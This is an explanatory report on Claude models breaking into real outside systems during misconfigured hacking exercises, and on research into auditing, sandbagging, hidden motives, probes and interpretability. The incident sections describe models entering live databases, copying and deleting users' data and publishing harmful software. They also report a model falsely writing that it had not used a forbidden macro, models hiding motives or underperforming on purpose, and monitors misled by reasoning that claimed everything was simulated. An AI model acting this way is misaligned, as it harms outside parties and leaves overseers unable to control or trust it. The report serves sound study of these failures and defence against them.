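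In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This turned up no other incident as serious.

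All four incidents happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built to measure hacking ability. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so it did. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. They worked for 10 to 34 hours without human intervention.

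| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut it down, looked elsewhere and entered an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
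| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had almost the same name, then copied users' data and deleted some of it | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut itself off from its target, tried to give up, and entered an outside system after the command to quit failed | The model used up its allowance of tokens |

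In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. The models had often written in their chain of thought that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and partly to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

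The September report examines the first three incidents in depth. Anthropic was less worried about the fourth because the model involved tried to give up eight times.

### Comparing what the models wrote with what they did

The investigators relied heavily on resampling. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence it was shown, and counted how often it did the same thing again.

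Researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1%. It could recognise the signs, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to explain them away.

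They then went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and strengthened the evidence that the target was real. With this change, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the extra evidence. Since doubt did not make it more cautious, this suggests that belief in a simulation was not the only thing that allowed it to act. When the evidence included an explicit statement that the system was live, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

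A reminder to stay within the exercise worked best when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A rule that appears only at the start of a 30-hour task may therefore have little effect by the end.

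Shortly after the model adopted its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers to questions that its actions might affect real systems. This rate fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the harmful software. Telling the model that nobody overseeing it would read the answer raised the rate from 13% to 27%.

These results show that the model's written reasoning was a poor guide to why it acted. They do not settle whether it internally represented the target as real. Anthropic investigated this with two tools that read activations. One describes a set of activations in a paragraph of plain English. The other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

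The evidence from both tools was weak. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the first tool's paragraphs described something real. Signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The first tool also gave stable signs of rationalising in about 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless. These descriptions might only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on, and the tool sometimes invents things. Anthropic regards these findings as inconclusive on their own, and the case for biased reasoning would be nearly as strong without them.

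The research model had tried harder to find out where it was, writing about 50,000 tokens while testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly decided that it was inside a replica. It made the same mistake in 75% of reruns. It stopped when it saw a real company's name, but when the investigators restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Whether 5.5% is dangerously low depends on how one decision relates to the next. If every stretch of ten actions brings a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, then

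chance of having stopped after *m* stretches = 1 − (1 − 0.055)ᵐ

which reaches one-half after about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. But if a model that has carried on once is more likely to carry on again, it may never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. A change to the instructions worked far better than waiting. When they told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

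Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be in the company's system. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model interacted with the system (67% of reruns, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction to keep out reduced it to zero.

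Different changes stopped each model, although the incidents look like the same failure from outside. More realistic surroundings would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real. The investigators found these differences mainly by changing each model's circumstances and watching what it did.

### Repairs that came before the diagnosis

Anthropic had made most of its operational repairs before it published the diagnosis on 9 September. On 31 August it reported that it had paused its security tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation, and built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment and alerts a person. It asked outside partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be completed. It also asked them to list what the model may access, and to tell the model not to use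 the internet rather than say that there is none.

The repairs did not require anyone to decide what Mythos 5 had believed. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation acts at an earlier step than whatever went wrong in the models, which is one of the conditions under which unexplained remedies have tended to work. But it can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test, and it does nothing to prevent harm from a model that people use outside a test.

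For that reason, Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. It found no single root cause, but it did find a decision it now regrets. Before release, it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and found the version trained without them more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

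Later, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and trained it further on a wider range of such alignment tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version had a median score of 2 in simulated scenarios, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. It had found a small difference between the versions in tests before release, but those tests did not show how much the difference would matter.

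The investigators also suspect that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real, though this became less common as training continued. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks in which a flaw blocked the intended solution. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments gives it another reason to suspect such tasks.

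Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents to find out whether newer models behave better. One was a security exercise that a model could solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. In another, the model was given ordinary technical work that it could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the environment during technical work |
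|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rate of severely harmful acts fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of just over 20%, so Mythos 5 may have been an unusually bad model, and its successors may have only returned to roughly the earlier level. The results for technical work are better evidence of progress, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than every older model.

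These percentages don't predict what would happen on the real internet, because the program running the simulations was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, whenever a model did serious harm in the security exercise, it had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic still finds the results worrying, because a model that does harm when it judges a situation to be fake will sometimes mistake a real situation for a fake one.

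### Monitors that the reasoning misled

Anthropic also ran several monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the company had built them after the incidents to detect attempts of this kind, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

Monitors designed for other purposes gave mixed results. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but they would also have blocked the exercises, because their instructions called for hacking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a monitor that checks each action before the model carries it out. That monitor would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because its transcript closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

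Another monitor reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm it had done. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either version raises an alarm, but this would cause more false alarms.

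This account of the incidents is Anthropic's own, and the company chose which experiments to run. It has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR is to see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

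### Keeping count of harm

OpenAI noticed its model's flattery within a weekend because so many people were using it. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident, although it had the transcript all along. Public health agencies try to avoid such delays by continuously collecting standard records of illness, and several researchers want to do something similar for AI.

Tempest-Walters proposes a record with eight fields for each occasion when a professional consults an AI system. The first three record the task, the AI's recommendation and the reasons it gave. The fourth grades how much harm a wrong answer could do. The next two score how well the recommendation follows the relevant policy and how well evidence supports the reasons. The last two record whether the professional overruled the AI and what they chose instead. A language model fills in the first six from the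 conversation, grading the potential harm and both scores as high, medium or low.

Suppose an AI system advises a bank to refuse a mortgage because the applicant has not worked for long. The advice may follow the bank's policy and still get a low score for evidence, because a short work history predicts little once income is stable. The loan officer looks again because of the low score and may approve the loan with conditions. From thousands of such records, the bank could learn which kinds of advice its staff most often have to correct.

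In a small pilot, Tempest-Walters used 19 fictional patients with rheumatic diseases. Each patient had three treatment plans, one each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists, for a total of 57. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every plan twice against the medical guideline for the disease. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for policy and 0.77 for evidence, where 1 is perfect agreement.

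For risk grades, the figure was only 0.16, even though Gemini gave the same grade both times in 88% of cases. It had rated 52 of the 57 plans (91%) as high-risk. Two people who each assigned that grade at random to 91% of plans would agree about 84% of the time, so 88% is little better than chance. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the method can distinguish dangerous decisions from minor ones.

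Repeatable scores can also be wrong. Gemini gave the specialists the best marks for following policy, but rated the evidence behind their plans at 1.95 out of 3, slightly below GPT-4's 2.11. Tempest-Walters attributes the lower rating to the specialists' brief explanations and their use of treatments whose supporting evidence was not in the guideline. The pilot used invented patients, so it could not test whether low scores go with worse results. The proposal includes that test in the last of its three planned stages.

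The method would also have missed the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, because it needs a written policy, a body of evidence and a responsible professional who checks the advice. Someone talking to ChatGPT alone has none of these, and Mythos 5 had none of them during its exercise.

Parikh and colleagues treat AI as an exposure and start with people's health instead of the AI's advice. They object to relying on companies' usage logs, which leave out everyone who does not use the product. They compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. They draw on a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for some personal purpose. But they report that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health, so researchers can describe who uses AI but cannot yet estimate how it affects their health.

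AI would be hard to study even with better surveys. A standard trial assumes that everyone in the treated group gets the same treatment and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Neither assumption holds for a chatbot, because it adapts to each user and people pass on what it tells them. Parikh and colleagues suggest using methods from the study of social networks to separate direct from indirect effects. They also want governments to require AI companies to share data, as governments already do for drugs and pollution.

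For now, the main public records are lists of incidents. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, describes the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news stories. Reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 the year's total had already passed that of 2024. It is tempting to read this as a rise in danger, but the number of reports depends on three things:

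reports = (uses of AI) × (harms per use) × (share of harms that someone reports)

If reports rise by 50% while use doubles, harms per use have fallen by a quarter, assuming journalists are as attentive as before, and by more if they have become more attentive. The database doesn't count total use, so nobody can calculate the rate from it. One of its editors told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media interest and that the reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience.

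The database is more useful for noticing new kinds of harm. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues have built a tool that uses a language model to sort incidents by type and severity, though they have not fully validated it. Mylius is also helping to adapt methods from disease surveillance that allow for noisy reporting.

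Lists of incidents rarely contain enough information to identify a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public reports usually leave out the model's chain of thought and other sensitive records. It uses the flattering GPT-4o as an example of a training fault whose cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had all the data. An outsider reading news stories would have had little chance of connecting the flattery to thumbs-up ratings.

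Ezell and colleagues borrow from air accident investigators, who trace a crash back from the pilot's error to the conditions and decisions that made the error likely. They recommend that developers of AI agents keep logs of what the agent did, documents on how they built it and details of the tools it used, and give these to investigators on request. Anthropic's investigators could rerun Mythos 5 from the moment it chose its plan only because the company had logged everything the model had read and written up to that point.

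## Internal inspection compared with behavioural testing

After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic's investigators learned a great deal from rerunning their models under altered conditions and much less from reading activations. But nobody knew for certain why the models had acted as they did, so nobody could check either method's conclusions. To test such methods, researchers train a model to misbehave in a way they have chosen, give it to investigators who do not know what is wrong, and count how often each tool leads to the right answer. They call the model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

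### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a contest of this kind, which they called an auditing game. Their model's hidden motive was to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, which stand in for human judges by scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the model acquired this motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

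Four teams with different levels of access searched for the motive, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped, so people often cite the game as a success for interpretability.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered more. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks through documents by meaning, was a good alternative to the internal tools. When some of the same researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training data had included the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that it was working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, the winners mostly found the cause in the training data. That is a legitimate method, but an outside investigator may not have the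 data, and some motives may not come from particular documents.

The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Investigators had to distinguish models that were sandbagging, or hiding their capabilities in tests, from harmless models with odd habits. They could not do so reliably. Transcripts and prompting misled them, and probes for deception gave better evidence but also raised false alarms about harmless models.

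Brief retraining worked better. Training on one correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants an accurate score does not need to know which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on a model that sandbags without having been directly trained to, as theirs were.

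### An automated investigator

Ranking tools by their results on one or two models is risky, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to show each one. Two copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one copy learned not to confess by imitating discreet replies, and the other went through stricter training that also penalised confessions.

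The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides plain chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
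| The model writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| A chosen opening for the model's reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat.

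The five internal tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training, and they lowered success by three to four points on models with the stricter training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then had the stricter training, no internal or behavioural tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, so good behavioural tools are not a general solution either.

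Several tools produced accurate clues that did not lead to more correct answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, the agent often neglected a tool. It never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, the agent followed false leads from misleading output. The models with altered activations, for example, often reported faults they did not have. Third, the agent could fail to form the right idea from a good clue. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed components related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

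The last problem also affects behavioural evidence. Summaries of another model's conversations plainly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agent reported flattery instead. A more capable investigator might do better with the same clues, so the ranking of tools could change as agents improve.

How effective a tool looks depends on what it is compared with. In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was sceptical about regulating AI. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

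### Asking the model to explain itself

An internal inspection tool adds nothing if it reveals a secret that the model would also reveal when asked a good question. A study that doesn't try such questions will still credit the tool. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and describes an experiment designed to control for it.

The models read ten facts about a situation and answer yes or no according to a planted rule. In one scenario the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on how closely anyone is watching, whether a log is running and how risky the request is. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation that cited the wrong facts, and a third had no training in explanation. There were 720 models in all, 20 for each combination of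 three scenarios, three kinds of explanation and four levels of complexity.

An investigator saw a model's answers in ten situations, and usually the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's answers in other situations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
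| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Asking models to explain themselves worked at least as well as every internal method when they answered truthfully, but was slightly worse than not asking when they gave false explanations. When the explanations were false, gradient-based attribution helped by about three to five points. This method calculates how strongly the model's answer would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent each fact. Relevance patching is a refined version of it. The sparse autoencoder gave no reliable gain in any column.

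Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let *D* be the sample answers, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new situation and *Y* the model's answer to it. If an ideal investigator makes the best possible use of everything available, then

accuracy with *D*, *V* and *W* − accuracy with *D* and *V* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The quantity *I* is the information that the tool gives about the answer beyond what the investigator already has. Suppose the tool's output changes her probability of a yes from *q* to *q*′. On average, her accuracy can't improve by more than the average size of that change, which Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits by the amount of information received. If a truthful explanation already settles the answer, *I* is zero and no tool can improve her accuracy. Otherwise the limit is loose, because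 it allows a gain of five points from only about 0.007 bits of new information per answer, and a yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit.

Most of the tools failed because they picked up what the text was about rather than what the model did with it. The researchers analysed why each tool's scores varied from fact to fact. For the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they most resemble, the identity of the fact explained 47% of the variation, and whether the fact belonged to the rule explained another 2%. For relevance patching, the two figures were 3% and 56%.

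Using gradients gives a small gain. A simple program that did not use the models' internals, but was given the general form of the rules, scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, close to relevance patching. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to invent a better internal method. It tested 78 versions and improved the score by only a point or two. The models were small and the rules artificial, so the results may not hold for a large model's real motives. But the investigators had the advantage of knowing which ten facts to consider.

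### Turning activations into sentences

The tools in these experiments mostly produce scores or lists of components for someone to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one that writes prose. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations *h* at one token and writes a short description *z*. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training adjusts both to make this error small:

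‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor cannot recover it, so the verbaliser learns to include more. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two parts could have developed a private code. To discourage this, the researchers trained both parts on English summaries written by Claude and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

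Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a further test on the model from the auditing game, in which an AI agent had no access to the model's training data. The agent uncovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other internal tools. This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a motive that an investigator could not have looked up, though the agent still failed in more than five out of six runs. The result also depended on which layer the tool read, and a version that read a later layer did not mention reward models at all. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents about the Oxford study, it often found them almost at once, and the new tool gave no benefit. When it could also search the post-training data, it mostly looked there instead,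 and the new tool raised its success rate.

Anthropic has also used the tool on models it was preparing to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal computation suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They found some that the company could correct, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

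In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use a macro (a kind of shortcut in code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. Anyone who read the program could have seen that the line was false, but the descriptions added evidence about its purpose.

The descriptions often contain errors. One included a reference to a particular Korean historical chronicle, but the text it described was about Korean records and never named that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims that can be checked against the text, not for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

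The method also takes too much compute to run on everything a model writes, because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines.

### Detecting unstated suspicion of a test

Anthropic most wants such a tool to find evaluation awareness that a model does not mention. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in Opus 4.6's replies. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. In tests of whether the model would do something destructive while programming, 16% of transcripts showed signs of awareness, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, where some descriptions included the benchmark's name. It was below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

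The researchers could not rely on the model's own account, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests tended to lower it. Shifting the model's activations towards a representation of being tested raised it, and shifting them away lowered it. These results make it likely that the measure detects something related to awareness of being tested.

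The percentages themselves mean little, because they depend on how many descriptions the researchers read. If each description has a 1% chance of mentioning a test, then

share of transcripts counted as aware = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

where *m* is the number of descriptions per transcript. With 50 descriptions the share is 39%, and with 10 it would be 10%. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, fewer transcripts counted as aware by this method than by simply reading what the model wrote.

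These readings roughly indicate whether the model recognises that it is being tested more often in one test than in another. They do not show how the model would have behaved without that recognition. Developers have estimated this by changing the test or the activations and running the model again.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues compared tools on unintended oddities in models' behaviour. An AI investigator read many responses to real users' messages, picked out surprising behaviour, then edited the message and reran the model to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Google's open model Gemma 3 misdescribed a small function for generating random numbers. The function had two inputs called "max" and "min", but it could return numbers larger than "max". When the investigator renamed the inputs "a"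 and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers a set of questions with known answers. They showed other AIs the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to substantially change the behaviour. Some of these AIs could also consult one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

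None of the tools improved the predictions. In the main trials on Gemma, they changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chance could explain all of these changes. The results were similar with predictors from three companies. Each researcher had helped build at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

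The natural language autoencoder's outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the message that mattered and the behaviour it caused. But among the edits that changed behaviour, the outputs stated the causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. Most of the tools in Pando had a similar weakness.

Defenders often reply that these tools are meant to suggest ideas, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this claim, taking four of the published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the replies in Russian, and describing only the behaviour to two older Claude models. They asked each model for five possible causes. In every case, both models included the right cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 out of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have helped. Still, a developer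 could have asked a chatbot for a few ideas before spending days training a tool.

The experiment favours behavioural methods because it includes only behaviour that someone can explain by editing a message. Without such an explanation, there would be no answer to score against. It also bars the tools from changing activations, since that would come close to running the experiment itself. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that pretends to be aligned. None of these comparisons includes a model that learned to pretend without being taught, so they leave the strongest argument for internal methods largely untested.

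### Why planted faults can mislead

The same kinds of tool helped in the auditing game and on some AuditBench models, but not on natural behaviour. One likely reason is that researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a small, concentrated set of examples, which tends to leave a conspicuous trace. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look at which concepts are active before it replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. But when "max" and "min" mislead a model, the cause is in the message itself, so there is no such concept to find.

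In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily tools detect it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool detected the quirk should then come mainly from the training method.

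The differences were large and followed few consistent patterns. A training method that made a quirk easy to read with one tool could make it hard to read with another. But quirks were often harder to read when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how real faults arise. They were generally much harder to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model's replies. Some real faults, such as OpenAI's goblins, also spread partly in this way.

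Planted faults can also make behavioural methods look worse than they are. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so there was no chain of thought to read. A model that decided to sandbag on its own might write down its plan. The sandbagging game and AuditBench both used models trained to hide what investigators were looking for, whereas users have noticed many faults in released models, such as GPT-4o's flattery, within days.

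### Alarms that explain nothing

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly at ordinary classification, which makes their poor results harder to blame on planted faults. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. A classifier built on a sparse autoencoder did worse than an ordinary probe. The autoencoder helped the team notice misleading patterns in the team's data, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could reveal such patterns about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a stronger method to compare with.

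A more basic problem is that a tool can reproduce activations well without finding their true components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true components were known. Three accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the components. Natural language autoencoders could have the same problem, since their training also rewards accurate reconstruction.

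DeepMind's result was good news for probes, but Marks objects to counting it as a success for interpretability. He argues that a probe used only as a classifier, without anyone examining what it has picked up on, is a non-interpretability method because it reads activations but does not explain anything. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where nobody has the examples needed to train a probe. For example, a model might say what it believes to be true, or what it believes the user thinks is true. If the two always agree in the data, labelled answers cannot distinguish them. Another researcher doubted that this would happen often in practice if people put as much effort into collecting examples as they put into interpretability.

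Probes are already in use where there are examples to train them on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify each message, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, because a probe reads activations the model has already computed.

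Their main difficulty was with long messages. A simple probe scores each token and takes the average, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose harmful tokens score 10, all others score −1, and an average above zero raises an alarm. Twenty harmful tokens in a message of 40 give

(20 × 10 − 20 × 1) / 40 = 4.5

The same 20 tokens in a message of 10,000 give an average of about −0.98, so the probe misses them. Kramár and colleagues tested using the highest scores instead of the average and got better results, without working out how the model represents a cyberattack.

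They also combined the probe with a language model. They used the probe's classification when its confidence was high and sent only the remaining messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide. Neither the probes nor the combination did much to stop attackers who kept changing their wording in response.

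Probes can also watch for misconduct by the model itself. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, studied reward hacking in three open models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports cheating in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. That range rests on a broad definition, which includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions were to solve the problem independently. To build its probe, Goodfire started from simple artificial examples of code and took

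*w* = average activations when cheating − average activations when not cheating

The more closely a model's activations line up with *w*, the more likely it is to be cheating. Goodfire examined what *w* responds to, which partly answers Marks's objection. One of the ordinary web texts that activated it most strongly was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Goodfire also reports that its probes detected cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. Because the company has a commercial interest, independent replication would be useful.

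Goodfire suggests using the alarms to find training environments that reward cheating, so that developers can fix those environments before training continues. This would remove a cause of cheating without requiring developers to know how the network produces it.

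## How researchers and laboratories set priorities

Experiments can compare internal and behavioural methods on today's models, but funding decisions also depend on what each kind of research might achieve in several years. The main evidence on that is the opinions of the researchers themselves. It is weak evidence because nobody can yet check their forecasts against results, and many of the researchers have careers or companies that depend on the answer. An opinion is stronger evidence when it comes with reasons others can check, or when it goes against work the researcher has spent years on.

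### The argument for understanding models first

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known plea for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that people cannot stop progress in AI but can still choose the order in which they build things. He wanted developers to be able to scan a model for a tendency to deceive or seek power, much as doctors scan patients, then retrain it and scan it again. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. Amodei thought that AI as capable as a country full of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he said interpretability was in a race with it.

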